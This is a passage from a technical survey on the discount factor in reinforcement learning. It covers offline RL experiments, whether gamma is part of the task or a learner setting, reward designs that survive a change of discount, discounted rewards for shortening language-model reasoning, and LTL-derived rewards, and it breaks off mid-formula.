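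Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy with up to 100 fragments of random behavior. They then trained several offline algorithms at the usual discount of 0.99 and at a lower one. These are the scores for TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the data, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100:

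| Simulated robot | Random fragments | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

On Walker2d, the lower discount reduced the score by 10 points with clean data and raised it by about 44 with noisy data. On HalfCheetah it made almost no difference. Each score averages only three runs, but the large differences are far greater than the reported variation. When Hu and colleagues added more good trajectories, the best discount rose. It also tended to be higher when the algorithm imitated the data more strongly, because imitation and a low discount can partly substitute for each other as regularizers.

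A lower discount also helped with large data sets when the algorithm had little other regularization. On a simulated robot hand, an algorithm with an ensemble of value networks scored 3.6 on a pen task at a discount of 0.99 and 97.1 at 0.95. On a door task, its score rose from 2.2 at 0.99 to 106.4 at 0.9. On a task of moving an object to a new place, its score stayed below 1 at both discounts.

Hu and colleagues explain this second benefit as pessimism. They prove that a lower discount gives the policy that is best in the worst of a set of possible worlds, which differ in where random jumps land. But this is a weaker result than the word "pessimism" suggests, because every world in the set uses one jump distribution for all states and actions, and by Rathnam and colleagues' theorem, any such distribution leads to the same optimal policy. Assuming the most favorable jumps would therefore give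 the same policy as assuming the worst. The lower discount doesn't single out unfamiliar actions, which may be why Hu and colleagues report that it fell short of the best offline algorithms. They call it "coarse" because one number affects every state and action.

One of their tests also changed the reward. In mazes where the agent receives a reward only at the end, they set that reward to 100 for the large maze and 50 for the medium one. With these rewards, a discount of 0.98 beat 0.99 by 45.7 to 37.8 in the large maze and by 73.6 to 71.0 in the medium one. The results may not hold for the standard reward.

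### Recent tests in deep learning

Recent experiments show that the best discount still varies a great deal between tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared 0.99 with 0.999 for four common algorithms on MuJoCo tasks that never end, scoring them by average reward per step. Overall, 0.999 was much worse, partly because deep learners become unstable near γ = 1. But on one version of Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, it was much better for three of the four algorithms, and TD3's improvement over a random policy grew about eightfold. On that task, 0.99 evidently gave too little weight to later rewards.

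In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned from recorded data to reach goals in mazes. A discount of 0.99 gave the best average result. On one large maze, the success rate was 66% at 0.98, 87% at 0.99 and 51% at 0.995. The sharp peak may not come from discounting alone, because the algorithm also uses the discount to set how many steps it skips when comparing states. At 0.995, the average skip was as long as some of the recorded attempts.

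Noise can also favor a higher discount. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that move atoms toward a stable arrangement. With TD3 and a lot of random exploration, a higher discount gave steadier learning and better results, while a lower one was preferable with little exploration. The paper attributes this to exploration making the immediate rewards noisy, so that it helps to give more weight to later ones. A low discount reduces the influence of errors in distant predictions but increases the relative influence of errors in the next few rewards.

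## Is the discount part of the task or a setting of the learner?

The discount factor, gamma, can be either, and it is usually both when someone has tuned the reward by hand. Some researchers treat gamma as part of the task because they think it expresses how someone values the future, or where one piece of work ends and the next begins. Others treat it as a setting of the learner. They think the task exists before anyone picks gamma, and that any gamma that leads to a good policy is acceptable. Booth and colleagues take neither side, because gamma formally belongs to the environment but people choose it as they would a setting. In this view, the reward and the discount form one specification.

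Formal definitions differ on whether the discount is part of the task. Jiang and colleagues list the evaluation discount among the five parts of an MDP. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also lists five parts, but leaves out the discount factor, gamma, and introduces it only with the return. Zhao thinks gamma should ideally come from the task. But lowering it makes deep learning much more stable even when the objective has no discount, and Zhao concedes that this makes it harder to separate the task from the settings of the learner.

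### Discounting as a preference

Economists treat the discount as a fact about a person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this to Koopmans, who derived a single constant discount factor in 1960. His two main assumptions were that people's preferences depend on the delays between rewards, not on calendar dates, and that people prefer the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards.

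Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that a rational agent doesn't have to discount at a constant rate. In his main example, an agent walks beside a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up.

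Some illustrative numbers show why no constant gamma fits. Suppose that jumping down from the middle path at once is worth 80, and jumping one step later is worth 70. Starting down from the high path is worth 70 at once and 60 one step later. With a constant γ, a step along the middle path must then pay 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. Staying on each path forever is worth

middle: (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ)

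high: (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ)

The middle path's computed value is exactly 10 higher than the high path's at every γ, although the agent values the high path 50 points more. At γ = 0.9, the computed values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path, as Pitis reports. Separate discounts remove the conflict. A reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 on the middle path, with a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path, reproduce all six utilities.

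Pitis derives this kind of discounting from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, which guarantee that a number can represent how much the agent likes each prospect. The other three require the agent to ignore actions it will never get to take, to rank plans the same way just before and just after it acts, and to give the very distant future a vanishing weight.

The axiom about ranking plans before and after an action produces the discount. The agent's utilities before the action and its expected utilities after it have to put the same plans in the same order. By expected-utility theory, two such scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

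utility before = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility after

The reward is the shift in zero point, and the discount Γ is the change of unit. Both can depend on the state and the action. Γ may exceed 1 in places, as long as rewards in the far future eventually fade. A constant discount requires a further assumption, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds as an axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which studies agents that choose partly at random, also derives a reward and a discount that depend on the state and the action.

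Pitis also proves that an engineer can pick any constant γ below 1 and still find a reward that makes the agent's truly best policy optimal, but the reward has to change with γ. In the cliff example, the reward for a step along the middle path must be −2 at γ = 0.9 and −9.2 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee covers only the best policy. Other policies may be ranked in the wrong order, as the middle and high paths were, so a learner that never finds the best policy may end up with a bad one.

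These results describe agents whose preferences are complete and consistent. An engineer who leaves gamma at 0.99 because it is the software's default hasn't expressed a preference about the future, and the axioms provide no reason to prefer 0.99 to other values.

### Discounts that mark where a task ends

In *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, White (2016) uses the discount to describe the structure of a task. White separates the environment, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, from the task, which includes the reward and a discount that can differ for each transition. A discount of 0 cuts off all later rewards, so it marks the end of an attempt. A single endless process can then describe a robot making repeated deliveries, with a discount of 1 on ordinary moves and 0 on the move that completes a delivery. Because the 0 separates one delivery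 from the next, changing it to 1 would change the task.

White demonstrates this with a simulated taxi that fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1. Turning adds a small penalty, which doubles when the passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi minimizes its turns on the way to the passenger, but it ends up facing the wrong way and has to turn with the passenger on board. Its total reward is −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 everywhere else, the taxi arrives facing a better direction and its total reward is −7.7. A constant discount should in theory have led to the same route, but numerical imprecision produced a worse one.

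White compares these routes by their undiscounted totals, so the 0.1 is also a setting that someone can adjust to get a better score. White recommends such discounts partly because they improve learning, and mentions Jiang and colleagues' shorter horizons as another way to improve it.

### An undiscounted task with a discounted learner

Jiang and colleagues treat only the planning discount as adjustable. For tasks that end, Knox goes further and advises designers to leave their objectives undiscounted, whether or not the algorithm uses a discount. Part of his reasoning is that people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting and that discounted returns are hard to interpret.

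Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. One route always takes 200 steps, and another takes either 10 or 500 with equal probability. Without discounting, the expected return is minus the average number of steps, which is −200 for the first route and −255 for the second, so the reliable route is better. At γ = 0.99 the expected returns are about −87 and −54, and the gamble looks better. This happens because discounting gives very little weight to the steps after the first 200.

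*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting a "mathematical hack" and shows how it can make an agent ignore a goal within reach. In its example, the goal is five moves away and the moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying away costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, going to the goal costs 15 in total and staying away costs infinitely much. With a discount factor below about 0.916, staying away has the lower total cost. The paper's preferred alternative is to give the agent an explicit action that ends the task.

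*XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up learning with recorded data, treats gamma as a setting of the learner. It computes gamma from episode length alone, making the effective horizon a fifth of the episode, and keeps the result between 0.95 and 0.995. Every 500-step task therefore gets a gamma of 0.99, whatever its reward. If someone tuned a reward for 500-step episodes under this rule and later doubled their length to 1,000 steps, gamma would rise to 0.995 and the per-step reward terms could count up to twice as much relative to the one-off terms.

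### Tasks that never end

Knox calls discounting a "seemingly necessary evil" in tasks that never end, because it keeps the return finite. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that it isn't necessary, and that it fails to define an objective once the agent's policy is too compact to treat every state separately, as with a neural network in a large problem.

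By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. When the agent can store a separate action for each state, such a policy always exists. A more limited agent may be unable to represent it, and the best policy it can represent may depend on the starting state.

For example, suppose a robot alternates between rooms A and B, which look identical to its sensors, so it has to press the same button in both. The red button pays 1 in room A and nothing in room B. The green button pays 1.2 in room B and nothing in room A. At γ = 0.8 the returns are:

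| Button | Starting in room A | Starting in room B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.78 | 2.22 |
| Green | 2.67 | 3.33 |

Red is better if the robot starts in room A and green is better if it starts in room B, so neither is optimal. But green earns an average of 0.6 per step and red earns 0.5, wherever the robot starts. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing average reward, which gives every policy a single score.

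One could instead score each policy by a weighted average of its discounted returns across states. Naik and colleagues object to weighting states by how likely the agent is to start in them, because a long-lived agent may never see those states again. Weighting them by how often the agent visits them is more sensible, but then γ has no effect on how policies rank. If the agent's starting state follows its long-run distribution, so do all its later states. Every step then has the same expected reward r̄, and the expected discounted sum is r̄/(1 − γ), which ranks policies by r̄ at any γ.

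Gamma is still more than a setting in common algorithms such as Q-learning, because they don't maximize this weighted score. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, and that choice can depend on gamma, as in the example with two loops. Naik and colleagues reject discounting as an objective, but they conclude that for such algorithms gamma "actually changes the problem being solved."

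Their argument doesn't cover tasks that end, where the total reward from the starting states is a natural objective. Average reward can also favor the wrong behavior when someone tuned the reward for a task that ends. The walking robot with the 50-point fall penalty did better with the careful gait at γ = 0.99. If the task instead continues after a fall, with the robot back on its feet at the next step, the fast gait earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 per step on average and the careful gait 0.75, so the fast gait does better. At γ = 0.99, most of the loss from a fall was the reward from future walking, which the robot now keeps. If getting up took k steps without reward, the fast gait, which falls ten times as often, would earn 100 points every 100 + k steps and the careful gait 750 points every 1,000 + k steps. The careful gait would then do better again once k passed about 38.

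### When the designer tuned the reward

The theorems that treat a low discount as a regularizer assume a fixed reward and a fixed evaluation discount. But a designer who tunes a reward by hand changes it until the behavior looks right at one discount, say 0.99, and often never chooses an evaluation discount.

If the designer then declares 0.99 to be the evaluation discount, the theorems apply to the finished reward, and a lower planning discount may still help if data is scarce. The theorems don't justify a planning discount above 0.99, because they cover only planning discounts no higher than the evaluation discount.

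A designer who cares about the long run might prefer an evaluation discount closer to 1. The theorems still hold, but the loss they bound may have little to do with what the designer wants. For example, the earlier agent receives 1 per step until it reaches a goal and 50 on arrival, and at γ = 0.97 it goes to the goal, as the designer wanted. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, staying away is worth 100, so going to the goal has a planning loss of 50.

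The usual advice is to raise the planning discount toward the evaluation discount as data accumulates. Here, that would make a working agent loiter, and better data would make it loiter more reliably. Similarly, the mountain-car agents that Knox and Stone trained on human feedback stopped reaching the goal as training at γ = 1 went on. More experience should have helped if a shortage of data had been the only problem with the long horizon.

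The example is consistent with the theorems. Jiang and colleagues ask how to do well on a given reward, and the agent does badly on that reward when it is evaluated with a gamma of 0.99. But it would be a mistake to assume that a higher gamma always brings an agent closer to what people want.

Removing the discount isn't neutral either. Knox compares a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but of nine published driving rewards that allow the comparison, seven give the crash a higher undiscounted return. For example, four steps of progress at +1 and a crash at −1 add up to 3, while the parked car gets 0. Without discounting, an agent would maximize these seven rewards more faithfully, even though they rank the crash above staying parked.

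### When a separate metric restores the distinction

Someone who regards gamma as a setting can reply that the designer should never have judged the agent by the tuned reward. If a separate task metric exists, the reward and gamma are both tools, and any pair that scores well on the metric is acceptable. In the loitering example, the metric would be the share of attempts that reach the goal. The agent at γ = 0.97 would score perfectly, and nobody would need to choose a discount for evaluating the tuned reward.

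This reply works where a metric exists, as one did in the experiments by Booth and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues. A task usually has a metric when someone can count or time its results, such as games won, minutes to land or answers that match a known solution.

But the theorems bound the loss in return, so once the metric replaces the return, the designer can no longer use them to predict which gamma is best and has to test several values.

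Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a metric is often hard. A good drive has to be safe, quick and comfortable, and a good walk has to look natural as well as cover ground. Ranking two acceptable drives means weighing safety, speed and comfort against one another, as the designer was already doing with the reward weights. A partial metric still helps. Counting arrivals and collisions would show that a car loiters or crashes, even if it couldn't rank a brisk drive against a smooth one.

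According to Knox, most problems in practice have only one reward function, which already includes shaping. He looked at eight driving publications with shaped rewards, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. Three reported performance as the return from the same reward they were testing, so readers can't tell from a high score whether that reward encourages the right behavior.

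### A discount that shortens reasoning

Sometimes a designer picks gamma for the behavior it produces. Language models that reason write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every extra word takes time and computing power. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used discounting to shorten this reasoning in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*.

Each step in their setup is one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model receives 1 at the end if a checking program accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer. With a lower γ, a correct answer is worth less the longer it takes. When γ is close to 1, the return is approximately

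p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the probability of success and L the average length of a successful attempt.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that for γ close enough to 1, the best policy in any finite set has the highest accuracy available and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful attempts. If γ is too low, the model gives up accuracy for speed. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time after 200 tokens has a higher return than one that is right 80% of the time after 100 tokens only if γ is above about 0.9988.

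In practice nobody knows where the switch points lie, so Ayoub and colleagues searched for them by lowering γ as far as they could without reducing accuracy on the training problems. They discounted only the reward for correctness and counted only the reasoning tokens toward the discount. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

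The table shows some of their results. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and the other tests are harder.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
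| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. Ayoub and colleagues chose each discount because it preserved accuracy in training, so the result shows that such a discount exists for these models, but other mild discounts might still reduce accuracy. Where needed, they let the discounted models generate more answers during training so that both versions learned from a similar number of tokens. When they varied γ on another small model, lower values reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

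In this work, gamma is both part of the task and a setting of the learner. It encodes a preference for short answers, which the reward for correctness doesn't contain, and Ayoub and colleagues tuned it like any other setting. The two roles cause no confusion because Ayoub and colleagues measured accuracy and length separately from the discounted return.

A small penalty per token would have nearly the same effect as discounting when γ is close to 1, but larger penalties behave differently. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty can teach a model to stop early instead of solving the problem. Suppose a problem takes 500 tokens and the model has a 30% chance of solving it. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, trying has an expected return of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so giving up at once is better. With γ = 0.999 and no penalty, the expected return is about 0.18. Discounting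 reduces the reward for success but never makes trying worse than giving up.

Different parts of a reward may also need different discounts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training with a separate gamma for each reward term. A low gamma worked better for the repetition penalty, since it tied the penalty to the tokens that caused it, while a high gamma worked better for correctness. With a lower gamma on correctness, the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

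The same pull toward short outputs is a defect when the task doesn't call for them. In *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), an agent builds formulas one symbol at a time to predict stock returns. Any γ below 1 favors shorter formulas, whether or not they predict well. The paper compared five values of γ from 0.5 to 1 on data from 300 large Chinese stocks, and γ = 1 gave the best results with both algorithms tested.

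*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes leaving the choice to the user. A model would train with several discounts, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible" or "Take as much time as needed." The discount would then represent the user's preference, much as economists use it to represent a person's preference.

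## Can a reward be made to survive a change of discount, or to suit a short one?

Both are possible, but the guarantees mostly cover small problems with finitely many states. A designer can look for a reward whose optimal policy stays the same over a wide range of discounts, so that changing gamma later does no harm. If the learner needs a low gamma, the designer can instead build a reward to match it, which makes the reward's dependence on gamma deliberate and often stronger.

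### The lowest discount that keeps the policy

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, start from a target policy, which specifies the action the designer wants in every state. A reward is correct if it makes that policy optimal. The reward's subjective discount is the lowest gamma such that the target policy stays optimal at every value from there up to the environment's own gamma. If the environment's gamma is 0.95 and the subjective discount is 0.3, the target policy remains optimal at any gamma in between.

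They wanted faster learning, not robustness. They drew about ten million random rewards for a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without touching lava and slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. Only 5,000 of the rewards were correct, and they trained Q-learning agents on those, always at the environment's gamma. They then counted the steps on which the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. Agents generally learned faster from rewards with a low subjective discount, although the correlation was imperfect.

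The random search found subjective discounts down to about 0.55. To go lower, Sowerby and colleagues used a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program chooses rewards between −1 and 1 that give the target action in every state a higher return than any other action, both at the environment's gamma and at a chosen lower one. The difference in return between the best and second-best action in a state is called the action gap, and the program makes the smallest of these gaps as large as possible.

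This brought the subjective discount close to zero. Over 100,000 steps, the resulting reward led to 88,364 correct actions, compared with 83,666 for the grid's usual reward. But learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount. Sowerby and colleagues suspect a form of regularization. Alternatively, very low values may leave too small an action gap.

The method has two limitations as a test of robustness. The program checks only two discounts, and a policy can be optimal at both but not in between, as in the earlier example with the return 6γ − 8γ². The subjective discount covers only reductions in gamma, so a reward that makes an agent loiter when gamma is above 0.98 can still have a low subjective discount in an environment with a gamma of 0.97.

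### A chain with subgoals

In another test, the agent starts at the left end of a row of 60 states and moves left or right until it reaches the goal at the right end. The environment's gamma is 0.95. Here Sowerby and colleagues count the target policy as optimal only if every action gap is at least 0.01.

With a reward of −1 per step, the smallest gap is at the left end, 59 moves from the goal, where a move to the left wastes a step. The wasted step adds an immediate penalty of 1 but delays all the later penalties, so the net loss is γ⁵⁹. This loss is 0.0485 at γ = 0.95 and falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.9249, so the subjective discount is 0.9249. Below that value, walking right is still optimal, but its advantage at the left end is less than 0.01.

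Suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 at the goal and, as encouragement, makes every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1. At the first subgoal, 57 moves from the goal, the agent can now step back and forth between the subgoal and the state next to it, for an average of −0.85 per step. Walking on averages −0.9 per step until the agent reaches the goal. The returns are:

back and forth forever: −(0.7 + γ)/(1 − γ²)

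walking on: −(0.7 + γ + γ²)(1 − γ⁵⁷)/(1 − γ³) + γ⁵⁷

At γ = 0.95, these come to −16.92 and −16.88, so walking on is barely better. At γ = 0.94, they are −14.09 and −14.43, so the optimal agent never reaches the goal. The optimal behavior changes at a γ of about 0.949.

| Reward | Subjective discount | Target policy optimal from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none, gap too small | any γ above 0 |
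| −1 per step | 0.9249 | any γ above 0 |
| −1 per step, 1 at the goal | 0.9238 | any γ above 0 |
| The same, with −0.7 at every subgoal | 0.9510 | 0.949 |
| The same, with subgoal rewards that rise toward the goal | 0.8232 | 0.8232 or lower |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.2128 | 0.2128 or lower |

The linear program produced the last two rewards. Agents learned faster with the rising subgoal rewards than with the constant ones, and the constant ones were worse than no subgoals. Rewarding every state was not enough, since a reward that did so with an action gap near zero did much worse than the program's version.

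The table also shows that a high subjective discount can have two causes. With −0.7 at every subgoal, lowering gamma changes which behavior is optimal. With −1 per step, the optimal behavior stays the same, but its advantage over the alternatives shrinks.

### A design rule that contains gamma

The linear program needs to know how every action moves the agent. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, a later paper from the same group, call this impractical and propose a rule that doesn't require it. The designer sorts the states into obstacles, ordinary states and goals, where obstacles and goals end the attempt. The three rewards must then satisfy

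obstacle reward < ordinary reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the value of wandering through ordinary states forever, which must be higher than the value of hitting an obstacle and lower than the value of reaching a goal.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is then Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy can improve on how soon or how often it reaches goals, or how long it avoids obstacles, without doing worse on another of these measures. Putting the rewards in the right order does not guarantee this. In the lava grid, 90.5% of 1,000 random rewards with lava lowest and the goal highest led to a policy that was not Pareto-optimal. One example gave −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary cells and 0 for the goal. At γ = 0.9, wandering forever has a return of −9, which is worse than the −1 for entering lava.

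The rule reproduces two earlier failures. It holds only below γ = 0.98, both for the car that lost 1 per step and 50 in a crash and for the agent that received 1 per step and 50 at the goal.

With a penalty per step and a goal reward of at least zero, a reward that satisfies the rule at one gamma satisfies it at every lower one, so it is enough to design for the highest gamma that anyone might use. If ordinary states give exactly 0, obstacles give a negative reward and goals give a positive one, the rule holds at every gamma below 1. But many policies can be Pareto-optimal, including fast, risky ones and slow, safe ones, and changing gamma can still shift the agent between them when the rule holds.

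For tasks with subgoals, Zhou and colleagues use more tiers and require each penalty to be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the one in the tier above. If there are six tiers, with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 in the tier just below it, the penalty in the lowest tier must exceed 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99.

### A substitute reward for a short-sighted learner

If the learner works only at a low gamma, a designer can change the reward to compensate. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) consider tasks of known maximum length where the goal is to maximize the undiscounted total reward. They look for a substitute reward whose discounted sum ranks behaviors in the same order as the undiscounted sum of the original.

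A reward can be adapted to any discount factor γ above 0 by dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ, counting from t = 0, which cancels the discount. In one example, going left gives 0.5 at each of two steps, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, 2 against 1, but an agent with γ below 1/3 goes left. At γ = 0.2, the adapted reward multiplies the second-step rewards by five, to 2.5 and 10. The discounted sums are then 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1 for left and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for right, the same as the original totals.

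This substitute has to depend on time as well as state, and it fits only one gamma. Reusing a substitute built for a gamma of 0.9 at 0.95 gives a reward 100 steps ahead about 220 times the weight it should have relative to an immediate reward. Tessler and Mannor suggest reusing learned substitutes in later training runs, which is safe only if gamma stays the same.

In practice, a neural network produces the substitute reward. It trains on pairs of recorded stretches of behavior, learning to give the stretch with the higher total under the original reward the higher discounted total under the substitute as well. This requires no additional experience but much more computation.

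They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using TD3 and attempts of up to 1,000 steps. The scores are undiscounted totals of the original reward, averaged over five runs:

| γ | Original reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
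| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

Tessler and Mannor conclude that the ordinary learner fails at discount factors above 0.99 because training becomes unstable. But its score at 0.995 is only 2% lower than at 0.99, well within the variation between runs, so the collapse happens between 0.995 and 1, and the substitute reward doesn't prevent it.

The gain at 0.99, from about 3,200 to 3,400, is smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary learner's runs (246). The gains at 0.97 and 0.98 are much larger, but the substitute reward still scores less there than the original reward does at 0.99. The method is therefore most useful to someone who can't raise gamma.

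### Lowering the discount and adding an estimate

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, compensate for a low discount with a rough guess, h(s), of the best return available from each state. The guess might come from an engineer's knowledge or from recorded data. The designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1 and trains with

learner's discount = λγ

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ × h(s′)

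where s′ is the next state. At λ = 1 this is the original problem, and at λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything later. If the guess equals the true optimal return, the agent finds the right policy at every λ.

This is the same term that was left over when the shaping and the learner used different discounts, with h as the potential. In that case it was unintended and could change the optimal policy, but here it is used deliberately to replace the future reward that the lower discount removes. How well it does this depends on how good a guess h is.

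Suppose the agent can take 1 now or 2 after 50 steps, and γ is 0.99. Waiting is worth 1.21, so waiting is better. At λ = 0.9, the learner's discount is 0.891, and waiting would be worth less than 0.01 without a guess. With a perfect guess, it is worth 1.21 again. If the guess is 20% too low along the way, waiting appears to be worth 0.97, and the agent takes the 1.

Cheng and colleagues split the loss from this method into a part due to imperfect learning, which a shorter horizon makes easier to reduce, and a bias due to the guess. If the guess is off by at most ε in every state, the bias is at most

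ε × (1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

Adding a constant to the whole guess doesn't matter, because only differences between states affect the policy. At γ = 0.99, the bound grows quickly as λ falls:

| λ | Learner's discount | Largest bias per point of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9405 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 2,550 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so at λ = 0.9 the bound is uninformative once the error reaches 0.84. The bound is also loose at λ = 1, where it allows a bias of ε even though the guess no longer has any effect.

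Cheng and colleagues show that a wrong guess causes less bias if its value for each state is no higher than what the agent could get by taking the best action and then receiving the guess for the next state. In a ten-state example, they used the returns of a random policy as the guess. These were low but rose and fell in roughly the same places as the optimal returns, and the agent found the optimal policy with λ at 0.5 or below. The returns of a short-sighted policy were higher at the starting state but misled the agent at λ = 0.5.

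In tests on simulated robots, with 30 runs per method, Cheng and colleagues raised λ during training so that the guess gradually lost influence. Agents with a guess learned from recorded data usually improved faster than standard agents, but the gain was minor on HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer the agents may have settled on a worse policy. Lowering the discount with a guess of zero brought no improvement, so the gains depended on the guess. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because they tuned the λ schedule on each robot after tuning the standard learner's settings.

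### Why a low discount can fail with the right reward

Sometimes the reward is fine at a low gamma, but the learning algorithm fails. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested an agent in a row of 50 states where the best policy is always to go left, whatever the discount. They updated every state and action equally often, so poor exploration couldn't explain a failure.

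An agent with a separate value for each state learned the policy at every gamma. When neighboring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, learning failed below a certain gamma, and more sharing raised that threshold. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes the action gaps 100 times larger, hardly changed the results. Neither did adding 100 to every value, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values. These results are evidence against the common explanation that a low gamma causes failure by making action gaps too small. A designer therefore can't expect to make a low gamma work by scaling up the reward.

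Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in gap size between states. With a single reward at the end of a row and reliable moves, the gap shrinks by a factor of γ with each step away from the reward. Over 40 steps, it shrinks by a third at γ = 0.99 and about a trillionfold at γ = 0.5. A learner whose errors are roughly the same size in every state can therefore be accurate enough near the reward but not far from it. They consider this explanation plausible but say it needs more experiments.

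Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of each value:

f(x) = c × ln(x + γᵏ) + d

The constants c and d only scale and shift the result. If we ignore the small term γᵏ, the values of a step toward the reward and a step away from it now differ by 2c × ln(1/γ) in every state. The number k sets how many steps away a reward can be before the learner can no longer detect it.

Averaging the logarithms of uncertain values underestimates their true average. For example, a coin flip between 1 and 0.01 averages 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The algorithm therefore first averages ordinary values in small steps and only then updates the logarithm. Since negative numbers have no logarithm, it learns separate values for rewards and penalties and uses the difference to choose actions. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that it converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning.

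The method worked at every gamma on the row of states, but on Atari video games it lowered the usable discount only modestly. In a search on six games, the best gamma was 0.99 for a standard deep Q-network and 0.96 for the logarithmic version. Van Seijen and colleagues then ran the logarithmic version on 55 games, with strong results. Gammas of 0.5 and 0.1 did not improve performance. They suspect that other settings, tuned for the standard version, did not suit such low discounts.

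### Deriving the reward and the discount together

When a task has a precise logical definition, a designer can calculate how large the reward and the discount need to be. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced one such method, which Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), also describes. The designer writes the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "eventually stay at A, and never enter C." Software translates the statement into a small state machine that tracks the agent's progress. The agent satisfies the task if it keeps returning to the machine's accepting states forever.

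The agent receives a reward of at most U on reaching an accepting state and nothing otherwise. The discount is 1 minus the reward on rewarded steps and γ on all others. An endless series of rewards of U then adds up to

U + (1 − U)U + (1 − U)²U + … = 1

If γ is close enough to 1 and U is small enough, a successful run returns nearly 1 and a failed run returns close to 0. The expected return is then close to the probability of success, which is the task metric.

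Shao proves that suitable values exist for any problem with finitely many states, and sketches how to choose them:

U = 1/C

γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + F)

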